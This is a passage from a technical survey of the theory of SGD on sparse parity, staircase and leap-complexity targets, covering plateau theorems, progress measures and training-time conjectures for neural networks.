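The weight grows smoothly throughout, but it has to outweigh the sum of 99 irrelevant bits, and the product of the three groups is informative only if it does so in every group. The error stays constant between t = 0 and t = ⅔, while w rises from 1 to 3, because the irrelevant bits sum to an odd number and no odd number lies strictly between 1 and 3. The curve is exactly flat there only because the starting weights are exactly 1. With other starting weights it is only nearly flat.

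The plateau theorem generalises this calculation. Let T(0.49) be the time at which the error falls to 49 per cent and T(0) the time at which it reaches zero. For k ≥ 3 and n/k inputs in each group, Barak and colleagues prove that

T(0.49)/T(0) ≥ 1 − O((n/k)^(1 − k/2)).

For k = 3, the last term shrinks like one over the square root of the group size. T(0.49) comes about two thirds of the way through training with 100 inputs per group, and about 97 per cent of the way through with 10,000. The full statement covers Gaussian starting weights, provided the product of the relevant weights is positive, which holds for half of all starts.

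The same equations show why larger k takes longer. Each weight's growth rate is the product of the others, so it grows slowly while they are small. If all weights start at 0.1 instead of 1, the relevant weights become infinite at time 1/((k − 2) × 0.1^(k−2)), which is 10 for k = 3, 50 for k = 4 and about 333 for k = 5. For k = 2 the equation is w′ = w, so growth is exponential.

The theorem concerns error, not loss, and the loss in this network is not flat. It equals −w³, so it falls from −1 to −8 by the halfway point, and an exact measurement would show the change. But the typical size of the output is then about 1,000, and distinguishing a correlation of 8 from sampling noise takes well over 17,000 examples. On batches of ordinary size, neither the loss nor the accuracy would show much change.

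The growth of one part of a solution can also depend on parts in other layers. Barak and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of squaring units on parities of up to four bits. Such a network can represent x₁x₂x₃x₄ by computing x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first hidden layer and multiplying them in its second. Neither pair is correlated with the label, so training the first layer alone cannot succeed. Training all the layers together succeeded from all ten random starts within 20,000 steps, on inputs of up to 30 bits. The first layer's gradient passes through the later layers, so it depends on how they combine the pairs. An intermediate result can therefore develop in the weights even if it cannot predict the label by itself.

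### What theory covers for more ordinary networks

Barak and colleagues prove that SGD on the simplified PolyNet succeeds with any batch size, provided the learning rate follows a special schedule. The number of steps is of order (n/k)^(2k−1), up to logarithmic factors. The full statements of this theorem and the plateau theorem each hold for only half of the possible starting weights.

Their theorem for standard ReLU networks is harder to apply to the experiments. It requires k to be even and n odd, starting weights of ±1, and hidden units in matched pairs whose outputs cancel at the start. The batch size must be of order nᵏ, which is more than 6 million examples for n = 50 and k = 4, ignoring constant factors. The experiments worked with batches of 32, and sometimes with batches of one. The proof uses a single large step to find S in the hidden layer, then freezes that layer and trains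 only the output weights. This shows that the first gradient contains enough information to identify S, but it does not describe the slow accumulation over many small batches that occurs during the plateau in practice.

Later proofs need fewer examples and describe that accumulation more closely. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved that standard SGD, training both layers of a ReLU network together, learns the parity of two bits from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Methods that keep the network's features nearly fixed need about n².

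Her proof tracks the part of each hidden unit's weights that points in a useful direction. At the start, this part is only about 1/√n as long as the unit's full weight vector. While the network's output is small, the units hardly affect one another, and in many of them the useful part grows exponentially, doubling about every 1.7 units of training time (steps times learning rate). This signal-finding phase takes time proportional to log n. In the second phase, the useful parts already dominate, and the network balances them so that it classifies all four combinations of the two bits correctly. This takes time proportional to only log log n, so for large n most of the training happens before the useful parts dominate. The product network shows the same pattern, but Glasgow's network and training method are ones that people actually use. Her result covers only k = 2 and requires batches of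 at least about n examples. She leaves batches of one as an open problem.

In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), Kou, Gu and colleagues reduced the number of examples for general k from about n^(k+1), in the ReLU theorem of Barak and colleagues, to about n^(k−1). With n = 50 and k = 4, the number falls from about 310 million to 125,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each example supplies about n numbers to each hidden unit's gradient, so the total is about nᵏ queries, which matches the SQ lower bound up to logarithmic factors. An exhaustive search would still need far fewer examples.

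Kou and colleagues use sign SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. Their version ignores gradient entries below a threshold and shrinks all weights by a fixed fraction at each step. The hidden units compute the kth power of their weighted sum, and their weights start at ±1. In about half of the units, the push from the gradient exactly cancels the shrinkage on the k relevant weights, so those weights keep their starting values. All the other weights decay exponentially. After a number of steps proportional to log n, almost nothing is left except the units and weights that compute the parity.

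Training gradually removes the irrelevant weights here, while in the product network it gradually grows the relevant ones. However, the method needs batches of about n^(k−1) examples, the proof does not extend to ReLU units, and using signs works well only if the relevant features line up with individual inputs, as they do here.

### Parity experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly take the plateau as given and study what shortens it or what happens inside the network. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses larger tasks than most of those above, with 2 relevant bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. With a fixed set of training examples, the test error of plain SGD stays on a long plateau before it falls. To shorten the plateau, the paper proposes changing only how the algorithm uses the gradient of the hidden weights. If this change works on the same target with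 the same data, then the length of the plateau depends partly on the optimiser. The kth-power units had already suggested that it depends partly on the network.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) separates the learning of internal features from the learning of the output layer that uses them. This distinction matters for sudden drops in loss, because a network may have formed useful features before its output layer uses them well. One of the paper's tests is the parity of 3 bits out of 40, with a ReLU network of 1,000 units and a Transformer modelled on the one that Barak and colleagues used.

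*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) tries to predict when learning succeeds. The paper maps the test error of networks trained on sparse parities with different amounts of data and different amounts of noise in the weight updates. The map has a sharp boundary between failure and success. A basic theoretical model predicted roughly where learning starts, but its boundary was blurred and shifted. With one more set of variables, the model reproduced the boundary's position and sharpness. It also reproduced the less obvious result that a moderate amount of noise reduced the number of examples the networks needed.

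Some results depend strongly on the type of network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a plain feedforward network with a Transformer on non-sparse parities, which involve about half the input bits. The Transformer coped better with wrong labels but had more trouble with long parities, while the feedforward network improved steadily with more data. When the number of training steps was fixed, more distinct examples could even lower the Transformer's final accuracy, because it learned more slowly. The Transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and the two networks also differed in learning rate and other settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

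### Could anyone have read the progress in advance?

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict the time remaining until success. This definition is broad enough that even a program that checks every set in a fixed order has a progress measure, which is the number of sets it has checked. Finding a progress measure for SGD therefore shows that training is not a memoryless search, but it does not by itself show how the network finds S.

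The most direct measure of progress is the size of the weights on the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues plotted these for a single sine-wave neuron and for a network of 10 ReLU units. The relevant weights gradually grew relative to the irrelevant ones, and the loss began to fall only when they had become larger than all the irrelevant ones. They also tracked the Fourier gap of a sine-wave neuron. It was positive at the start and tended to grow, which their theory does not explain. Both measures require knowing S, and computing the gap exactly also requires averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also uses knowledge of S to measure progress directly.

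A third measure, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, does not require knowing S. In the random-walk picture, drift eventually exceeds noise, so this number grows faster than it would if there were nothing to learn. Barak and colleagues compared a network learning a parity with one trained on pure noise, and this measure differed clearly between them even while the loss was flat. The comparison does not require knowing S either, because the baseline is a second copy of the network trained on random labels.

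The weights can also reveal S before accuracy rises. In the simplified PolyNet with exact gradients, only the relevant weights ever move, so checking which weights have changed identifies S almost immediately, while the error is still 49.8 per cent. Under ordinary SGD, noise moves every weight. But if the drift is constant, the ratio of drift to noise grows like √t, so halfway to any given step it has already reached 71 per cent of its value at that step. Subtracting the starting weights may therefore make it possible to identify S somewhat before the network predicts the parity well. Barak and colleagues also mention an efficient algorithm by Goldreich and Levin that recovers S from any classifier whose accuracy on the parity is above 50 per cent by a fixed margin, so a network that is right 55 per cent of the time is enough.

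All of this relies on knowing what kind of rule to look for. The largest weight change shows that the network is learning something, but not what it is learning or when the loss will drop. Barak and colleagues did not try to predict the drop from it. Picking out the weights that have moved most is useful because the solution is known to be a small set of inputs. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm likewise assumes that the target is a parity.

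A related task shows how much such measures depend on the problem. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies networks that learn to decide whether two whole numbers have the same parity, meaning both are even or both are odd. The networks first fit their training examples and only later become accurate on new ones. The study adapted three progress measures from earlier work on sparse parity and modular addition. The first, a restricted version of the loss, began to fall only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the ordinary test loss. The second, which measures how strongly the network amplified the useful features, changed at about the same time as the test loss and so gave no warning. The third, the movement of the weights, levelled off early in training, when the network could not yet generalise, so anyone relying on it would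 have wrongly concluded that learning had finished.

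## Staircase functions: targets that can be learned one variable at a time

A single parity has no simpler part that a network could learn first, so the network has to find all k relevant bits from one faint signal. Adding simpler parts to the target changes this. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be three relevant bits at unknown positions among the n inputs, and compare

z₁z₂z₃ with z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Both functions depend on the same three bits. The sum is a staircase function because each monomial adds one new variable to the one before. Its value is 3, 1, −1 or −3, and z₁ alone gives the correct sign on three quarters of inputs. A network that always outputs 0 has a squared loss of 3. The loss falls to 2 when the network has learned z₁, to 1 when it has also learned z₁z₂, and to 0 when it has learned all three monomials.

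The staircase is easier to learn than the parity, even though its description is longer. The order of its variables matters, so with n = 50 there are 117,600 possible staircases, and identifying one takes about 17 bits, compared with about 14 for the parity.

A linear method fixes a list of features before it sees any labels and learns only how much weight to give each one. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, point out that every linear method needs at least on the order of n³ examples to learn either the staircase or z₁z₂z₃. They then prove that SGD on a two-layer network can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to n, but cannot learn z₁z₂z₃ from so few under the same conditions.

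A staircase function is easier to learn than a parity for a learner that measures correlations one after another, because each variable it finds narrows the search for the next. With n = 50, the learner finds z₁ by measuring the correlation of the label with each of the 50 bits. It then finds z₂ by trying the 49 products of z₁ with another bit, and z₃ by trying 48 more products, for a total of 147 measurements. The parity has no intermediate correlations to find, so the same learner may have to try all 19,600 sets of three bits.

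### How each term reveals the next variable

Gradient descent on a staircase follows much the same sequence. Take one hidden unit with output weight a and weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ on the three relevant bits, and suppose n is so large that these three weights are practically zero at the start. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent changes the weight uᵢ at the rate

a × average of f(z)·zᵢ·σ′(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + u₃z₃),

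where f is the target and σ′ is the slope of the unit's response to its weighted sum.

At first all three weights are zero and the slope is the same for every input, so the rate is proportional to the correlation between the target and the single bit zᵢ. Only z₁ appears on its own in the staircase, so only u₁ changes.

Once u₁ has grown, the slope varies with z₁ and is approximately a constant plus a multiple of u₁z₁. In the average for u₂, this u₁z₁ term is multiplied by z₂ and by the target's term z₁z₂. The z factors multiply to 1, so the average is no longer zero and u₂ grows at a rate proportional to u₁. When both weights have grown, the slope also contains a multiple of u₁u₂z₁z₂, which combines with z₁z₂z₃ in the same way to make u₃ grow.

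Abbe and colleagues work out the leading terms for a staircase of any length. If a = 1 and all the derivatives of the unit's response at zero are 1, as they are for the exponential function, the first three weights are

u₁ = t, u₂ = t²/2, u₃ = t⁴/8.

At time t = 0.1, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125. Doubling the time doubles u₁, multiplies u₂ by 4 and multiplies u₃ by 16. All three grow smoothly, but each stays tiny until the ones before it are reasonably large.

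For the parity z₁z₂z₃, each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two, as in the simplified PolyNet, so if all three start at zero, they never change. In a real network, the starting weights are about 1/√n in size, so the product of two of them is about 1/n. By contrast, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) note in *SGD learning on neural networks* that the initial signal from z₁ does not shrink as n grows.

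### The 2021 theorem and its unusual network

Staircase functions come from Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*. Their definition has two conditions:

- Whenever the function contains a monomial of two or more variables, it also contains a monomial with exactly one of those variables removed.
- Every nonzero coefficient lies between 1/M and M in absolute value, for some number M.

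Every monomial is therefore the last term of an increasing chain that starts from a single variable. Chains can branch, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₁x₄x₅.

The theorem gives a network and a training method that learn any such function to within a chosen error. The time and number of examples required grow at most polynomially in n, M and the number of monomials, and in the inverses of the error and the allowed failure probability. There is no separate limit on the number of relevant bits. For example, the theorem covers a staircase through all of 100 input bits because it has only 100 monomials, even though one of them is a 50-bit parity that gradient descent could not feasibly learn if it were the whole target.

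The guarantee is about growth rates and is not a practical estimate of running time. In the explicit version, the bound is a product of the quantities above and the network's width, raised to the power 172,368.

The network has many layers, and random sparse connections link its units to the inputs and to the previous layer. Each unit squares a weighted sum and adds a constant. This lets a unit multiply two bits, since (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1 = x₁x₂. The network's output is the sum of all its units. Training starts with every weight at zero and proceeds one unit at a time, layer by layer. For each unit, the algorithm slightly changes the weights at random, runs SGD on them alone until the gradient is almost zero, and then sets the small weights to exactly zero.

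Abbe and colleagues trace this procedure for the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A unit connected to x₂ and the constant 1 could learn to output x₂, but x₂ is orthogonal to the target and would only raise the loss, so the unit stays blank. Training eventually reaches a unit connected to x₁ and the constant, which learns x₁ and leaves an error of x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A later unit that receives x₁ from the trained unit and x₂ from the input then reduces the loss by learning x₁x₂. Another unit removes the remaining error, x₁x₂x₃, in the same way.

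The sparse connections simplify the analysis because, with high probability, no unit ever receives input from more than two active sources, so the only new feature it can learn is their product. The proof also needs a stronger penalty on weights from earlier units than on weights from the inputs, because errors could otherwise grow exponentially with depth. Abbe and colleagues regard all these design choices as aids to the proof and conjecture that ordinary networks also learn staircase functions efficiently.

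Their experiments support this. They used ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to its input, with 5 layers of 40 ReLU units. With n = 30, they trained the same network by online SGD on a ten-step staircase and on its top monomial alone, x₁x₂…x₁₀, which is one of about 30 million possible products of ten bits. The error fell almost to zero on the staircase, but on the monomial the network did no better than a trivial prediction. The Fourier coefficients of the network's output showed that the staircase's terms emerged in order, from x₁ up to the product of all ten bits.

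A staircase of ten terms has larger labels than a single monomial, which might have made it easier to learn. In further experiments with a fixed set of 60,000 examples, Abbe and colleagues divided the staircase by √10 to give both targets the same average squared size. The outcome was the same, as it was for five-step staircases on 100 Gaussian inputs and seven-step staircases on biased bits. ResNets also learned a double staircase with two chains of seven. These runs don't show that the networks would still fail on single monomials with longer training, but the comparison is fair because each pair of targets used the same network and training settings.

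### Merging the chains

The 2021 theorem left open which functions a network cannot learn in this way, and its polynomial bound was too coarse to distinguish n examples from n³. The 2022 paper settles both questions for two-layer networks and a slightly wider class of targets. A function has the merged-staircase property if its monomials can be ordered so that each has at most one variable that is not in any earlier monomial. The other variables in a monomial may now come from several earlier ones.

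| Function | New variables at each step | Merged staircase? |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ | z₁, then z₂, then z₃, then z₄ | Yes |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ | z₁, then z₂, then z₃, then none | Yes |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | z₁, then z₂, then z₃ and z₄ together | No |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | z₁, then z₂ and z₃ together, then z₄ | No |

Neither merged staircase in the table meets the 2021 definition. For example, removing a variable from the first function's z₂z₃ term leaves z₂ or z₃, and neither is a term in that function.

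Abbe and colleagues fix a target on k bits and let n grow. The target is learnable with order-n examples if, for any desired error, some multiple of n examples is enough, where the multiple can depend on the target and the error but not on n. They prove that only merged-staircase functions are learnable in this sense, and that almost all of them are.

The proof replaces the network with a much smaller system. As n grows, the starting weights on the k relevant bits shrink to zero, and the irrelevant bits together affect a hidden unit like a single source of Gaussian noise. Then k + 2 numbers describe each unit: its output weight, its weights on the relevant bits, and the size of the noise. SGD can learn the target from order-n examples exactly when the smaller system can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. In a simulation with n = 100, 100 hidden units and a four-step staircase, the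 smaller system tracked the real network until training converged, and the terms again appeared in order of length.

### Why a missing step stops the simplified system

For the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the weights on z₁ grow as before. If no unit yet has any weight on z₂ or z₃, the network's output and the slopes of its units depend only on z₁. Every term in the gradient for u₂ then contains a single factor of z₂ or z₃, which averages to zero, so the gradient is zero. The gradient for u₃ is zero for the same reason, so both weights stay at zero permanently.

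The system has reached a saddle point, where moving u₂ and u₃ away from zero together could lower the loss, but the gradient has no component in that direction.

The same argument works for every function without the property. We can collect as many of its monomials as possible in an order that adds at most one new variable at a time. Each leftover monomial contains at least two variables that the collection lacks, and the weights on those variables never change. The loss therefore cannot fall below the sum of the squared coefficients of the leftover monomials. For z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄, a network that outputs 0 has a loss of 3, and training cannot bring the loss below 1, whatever the learning rates.

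At any finite n, the starting weights are small but not zero, so SGD eventually leaves the saddle, after a time that depends on how many variables it must learn at the same time. The theorem rules out success only when SGD is trained on order-n examples.

This limitation extends beyond two-layer networks. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, prove that the merged-staircase property is still necessary for learning with noisy gradient descent whenever training treats all input positions alike. Fully connected networks of any depth meet this condition when they start from the usual random weights.

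### Why the property is only nearly sufficient

Abbe and colleagues prove that networks can learn a simple chain such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, with any nonzero coefficients, for a wide range of smooth units. They train the hidden weights briefly, then freeze them and train the output weights.

The second phase works because the hidden units have become different enough. During the first phase, each unit keeps its own random output weight a, between −1 and 1, and its weights on the three relevant bits become proportional to a, a² and a⁴. The unit's component along a monomial is roughly proportional to the product of the weights on that monomial's variables, which gives a for z₁, a² for z₂, a³ for z₁z₂ and up to a⁷ for z₁z₂z₃. All eight monomials on three bits, including the constant, have different powers of a, because each number from 0 to 7 is a different sum of 1, 2 and 4, using each at most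 once. Different powers are linearly independent, so the output layer can combine the units into any function of the three bits.

Merged staircases in general do not produce such a neat pattern, and in some of them symmetry keeps the units too similar to fit the target. One example is z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, which stays the same when z₁ is swapped with z₂ and z₃ with z₄. In the simplified system, every unit then has equal weights on z₁ and z₂, and equal weights on z₃ and z₄. The network's output must therefore have the same coefficient on z₁z₃, z₂z₄, z₁z₄ and z₂z₃, but the target's coefficients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The best shared value is ½, which leaves a loss of 1.

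It is less clear whether z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ can be learned. The function is symmetric in its three variables, so the weights on them stay equal and each unit depends only on the sum X = z₁ + z₂ + z₃. The network can still represent the target, which equals (X³ − X)/6, but in simulations by Abbe and colleagues the simplified system stopped well short of zero loss. They did not prove that it fails for every choice of unit and starting weights. When they changed the target slightly, to z₁ + 0.99z₂ + 1.01z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, the system learned it.

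Their general theorem shows that if the monomials form a merged staircase and their coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution, the function is learnable with probability 1, so such exceptions have probability zero. The proof uses units that add 1 to their weighted sum and raise the result to the power 2^(8k), or nearly 17 million for k = 3. The proof also covers almost any other polynomial of that degree and extends, with some caveats, to other smooth units.

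The exceptions could still matter, even though they are "infinitely rare", because functions that people care about often have exact symmetries, as Abbe and colleagues acknowledge. The majority vote of three bits has the same four monomials and the same symmetry as the doubtful example. Symmetry alone doesn't prevent learning, since z₁ + z₂ is symmetric and learnable. The theorem also sets no limit on how many more examples a network needs as the coefficients approach a case that fails.

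### What a fixed list of features cannot do

Linear methods include kernel methods and networks whose hidden layer stays at its random starting weights. Given m examples and q features, a linear method can output only combinations of at most m or q functions, whichever is smaller. These functions depend on the inputs and features but not on the labels. With n = 50 input bits, there are 19,600 orthogonal three-bit monomials. Combinations of D functions can capture, on average, at most D/19,600 of the squared norm of one such monomial. Capturing half on average therefore takes at least 9,800 features and 9,800 examples. With n = 1,000, it takes at least about 83 million of each.

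Adding z₁ and z₁z₂ to the target doesn't help a linear method learn the third term, z₁z₂z₃. The method can learn z₁ from relatively few examples, but doing so doesn't change its features. In a network, however, the hidden weights move towards z₁, which changes the gradient for the other bits.

Abbe and colleagues conclude that SGD needs order n examples for almost every merged staircase whose longest monomial has k ≥ 2 variables, while linear methods need order nᵏ. If the length of the staircase grows slowly enough with n, SGD still needs only polynomially many examples, while linear methods need superpolynomially many. The SQ bounds that rule out learning long parities could not have shown this gap, because staircases are easy for SQ learners that can base each query on earlier answers.

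### What the assumptions leave out

The theorems assume that the input bits are independent and uniform, and the distinction between parities and staircases depends on it. If each bit has an average of ½, it can be written as ½ + v, where v averages zero. The parity of two bits becomes

(½ + v₁)(½ + v₂) = ¼ + ½v₁ + ½v₂ + v₁v₂,

which is a staircase in v₁ and v₂. The same happens with longer parities, so a biased input supplies the lower steps that the uniform one lacks. Abbe and colleagues expect a version of their 2021 theorem to hold for biased bits, with small changes to the network. Inputs that depend on one another, as in most real data, fall outside both papers.

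The 2022 theorem also keeps k fixed, which hides how fast the number of examples can grow with k. For simple chains, its proof gives a number that grows like n multiplied by e^(eᵏ), a factor of about 5 × 10⁸ for k = 3 and 5 × 10²³ for k = 4. The simulations needed far fewer examples, but the 2022 paper conjectures that two-layer networks do need a number exponential in k. With k fixed, the theorem also doesn't depend on how many earlier terms a new monomial combines. For example, z₁ + z₂ + … + z₂₀ + z₁z₂…z₂₀ is a merged staircase, although its last term multiplies twenty separate bits in a single step. Depth probably matters more when k is large, and *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) treats both kinds of staircase as special cases of a hierarchy for deep networks.

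The 2022 results describe the mean-field regime, in which the output is an average over many hidden units and training takes many small steps on fresh examples. Abbe and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that the mean-field approximation is reliable only up to a number of steps proportional to n, so it can be used to show that a target takes longer than that but not how much longer. The theory also requires smooth units, which excludes ReLUs, and the proofs that training succeeds assume that the layers are trained one at a time. Learning in order does not seem to depend on these restrictions. The simulation with n = 100 trained both layers together, and the ResNets of 2021 had five layers of only 40 ReLU units each.

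## Leap complexity: how the largest missing step sets the training time

The merged-staircase theorem identifies which targets a network can learn from order-n examples, but not how much longer the others take. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ lacks one step and a lone product of ten bits lacks nine, yet both fail the theorem's test. In their 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues measure what is missing with a single number, the leap, and conjecture that training time grows as a power of n, with the exponent determined by the leap.

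### Counting new variables

To compute the leap of a function, put its monomials in some order and count how many variables each one adds to those before it. The largest of these counts is the cost of that order, and the leap is the lowest cost that any order achieves. If the monomials are the products over the sets S₁, …, Sₘ, then

leap = minimum over all orders of the largest |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|,

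where the bars count the variables that are in Sᵢ but in no earlier set. Three examples show how this works:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ has only one monomial, which adds seven variables, so the leap is 7.
- z₁ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ has two monomials with no variable in common. The longer one adds six variables in either order, so the leap is 6.
- z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ adds one variable, then two, then four (z₄ to z₇), so this order costs 4. No other order costs less, and the leap is 4.

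We can find the leap without trying every order by taking the monomial that adds the fewest new variables at each step. This works because taking a monomial never increases the number of new variables in the others. Apart from constants, the merged staircases are exactly the functions with a leap of 1.

The size of a nonzero coefficient does not affect the leap. Adding 0.001z₁ to a target can therefore lower its leap as much as adding z₁, although a network would need far more examples to detect such a weak term. The conjecture treats such differences as constant factors.

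### What the conjecture predicts

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for a target with leap L, online SGD takes about n^max(L−1, 1) steps to reduce the squared error to any fixed small value, ignoring logarithmic factors. The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose size is at most a power of n and whose random starting weights have no preferred direction. The inputs are uniform bits or independent Gaussian numbers, the target depends on a fixed number of them, and each step uses one new example. Each step computes a gradient for the weights on all n inputs, so the total computation for a network of fixed size is about n^max(L, 2). As with merged staircases, the conjecture excludes exceptional target coefficients that have probability zero.

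The table shows this for three targets on the same six bits, with n = 100. The second column gives the information needed to identify the relevant positions and their roles.

| Target | Bits to identify it | Leap | Online steps | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 30 | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 34 | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 40 | 1 | 10² | 10⁴ |

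At a thousand steps per second, the first target would take nearly four months, the second ten seconds and the third a tenth of a second. These figures ignore constant factors, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. As with the three-bit staircase, the target with the longest description is the fastest to learn. A linear method needs on the order of n⁶ examples for each of the three.

An extra term helps most when it divides the largest leap evenly. Adding z₁z₂ to the six-bit product leaves a leap of 4, which takes about 10⁶ steps, while adding z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅ leaves a leap of 5, which takes about 10⁸. Adding both z₁z₂ and z₁z₂z₃z₄ reduces the leap to 2, which takes no more steps than the full staircase, apart from logarithmic factors.

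### Where the exponent comes from

Abbe and colleagues explain the exponent by comparing drift with noise, as in the random-walk picture of sparse parity. Suppose a hidden unit must learn L variables at once, and its weights on them all equal w. At the start, w is about 1/√n. The average gradient on each of these weights is proportional to the product of the other L − 1, so each step adds about ηw^(L−1) to the weight, where η is the learning rate.

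For L ≥ 3, w grows as in the simplified PolyNet, and a start at 1/√n requires

ηT ≈ n^(L/2 − 1),

where T is the number of steps. Each step also adds random noise of size about η, which accumulates to about η√T. The noise must stay below the starting weight, or it will drown the small signal that the weight supplies:

η√T ≤ 1/√n.

Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T ≥ n^((L−1)/2), and therefore T ≥ n^(L−1). For example, with n = 100 and L = 3, ηT must be about 10 and η√T at most 0.1, which requires 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. L = 4 requires a million steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. A higher learning rate would speed up the drift, but the noise would overwhelm the weights before they had grown.

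The weights on irrelevant inputs also change, but each changes at a rate proportional to w^L times its own value. By the time w is large, they have changed by only a constant factor, so they are still about 1/√n in size.

When L = 2, the push on w is proportional to w, so w grows exponentially and ηT needs to be only about log n. When L = 1, the push doesn't depend on w. In both cases T is about n, apart from logarithms, which is why the conjecture has a minimum exponent of 1. Having to learn two variables together therefore adds little training time, consistent with Glasgow's proof that SGD learns the parity of two bits from about n examples. Training time rises steeply only when three or more variables must be learned together.

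### From one saddle to the next

A target with several gaps produces several plateaus. The network first fits the monomials that are easiest to reach, and the loss drops. The network then stays near a saddle, where the gradient barely indicates which variables come next. If the next monomial adds L variables, the relevant weights take about n^(L−1) steps to grow, and the loss drops again when the network fits that monomial. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

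Abbe and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 input bits with the target

z₁ + z₁z₂…z₅ + z₁z₂…z₉ + z₁z₂…z₁₄,

which adds 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables in turn. They trained both layers of a network with 300 hidden units together, at a constant learning rate of 0.004. The network learned z₁ in roughly n steps. The five-bit and nine-bit terms took about n³ steps each, or a million, and the fourteen-bit term took about n⁴, or 100 million. On its own, the fourteen-bit product would need about 10²⁶ steps according to the conjecture.

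If the plateaus have these lengths, the last one fills about 98 per cent of the run. On a linear time axis, the curve would show a small early improvement, then one long plateau and a sudden drop, even though the network learned nine of the fourteen variables near the beginning.

Experiments at a single value of n cannot confirm an exponent, because at n = 100 a constant factor of 100 looks the same as an extra power of n. Abbe and colleagues also trained five-layer ResNets on z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ with n = 50, 100, 200 and 400. The plateaus became more pronounced as n grew, as the conjecture predicts if escaping the saddles takes a growing share of the training time. In another ResNet, with 50 input bits, the first layer learned the relevant variables in stages.

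The same caution applies to two earlier runs. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues took the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and removed one or two of its middle steps:

| Target | Leap | Examples before escape | n^max(L−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | about n², or 10,000 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | about n^2.7, or 250,000 | 10,000 |

The set-up was otherwise the same as in the full-staircase simulation (n = 100), with batches of 150 new examples. This time the simplified system stayed at the saddle permanently, while the real network escaped. The larger leap took longer, as expected, but both runs needed many more examples than the powers of n alone imply. Constants and logarithms could account for the difference, since the square of the natural logarithm of 100 is about 21. These runs therefore support the ordering of the two targets but provide little evidence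 about the exponents.

In the 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues guessed that a leap of L > 2 would need only about n^(L/2) examples, or 1,000 for a leap of 3 when n = 100. By 2023 they had replaced this with n^(L−1) for online SGD and kept n^(L/2) as a conjecture for training that reuses examples.

### The information exponent for a single direction

The leap extends a measure that Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced in 2021 for simpler targets. As Bruna and Hsu explain in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), the inputs are n independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is g(s), where s is the input's component along one unknown direction. The learner knows g and must find the direction.

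For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials play the role that monomials play for bits. The first three are s, s² − 1 and s³ − 3s. They are uncorrelated with one another, and any reasonable function g is a weighted sum of them and a constant. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the learner's direction and the true one. Apart from a constant, the correlation between the learner's output and the label is

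α₁²r + α₂²r² + α₃²r³ + …,

where αⱼ is the weight of the jth Hermite polynomial in g, after scaling each polynomial to an average square of 1. The information exponent is the lowest j for which αⱼ is not zero.

A random direction in n dimensions has an r of about 1/√n, so the first nonzero term determines the signal's strength at the start. If that term is α₁²r, the correlation rises at a constant rate as r increases, which the learner can detect immediately. If it is α₃²r³, the rate is proportional to r², which is about 1/n at the start. Online SGD needs about n steps when the exponent of r in the first nonzero term is 1, n log n when it is 2, and n^(j−1) when it is j ≥ 3.

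A small change to a formula can therefore greatly change the training time. The function s³ equals (s³ − 3s) + 3s, so it contains a linear term and its exponent is 1. Subtracting 3s removes that term and raises the exponent to 3, which increases the expected training time from about n steps to about n². Abbe and colleagues saw this contrast in a five-layer ResNet with n = 500, which got stuck on a plateau when the target was the third Hermite polynomial alone, but not when they added s to it.

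The information exponent describes only the saddle at the start of training, which is enough when there is only one direction to find. The leap also covers the later saddles. For Gaussian inputs, it counts each new variable by the degree of the Hermite polynomial in which that variable first appears. The third Hermite polynomial of one variable, s³ − 3s, therefore has a leap of 3, as does the product of three different variables.

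### What has a proof

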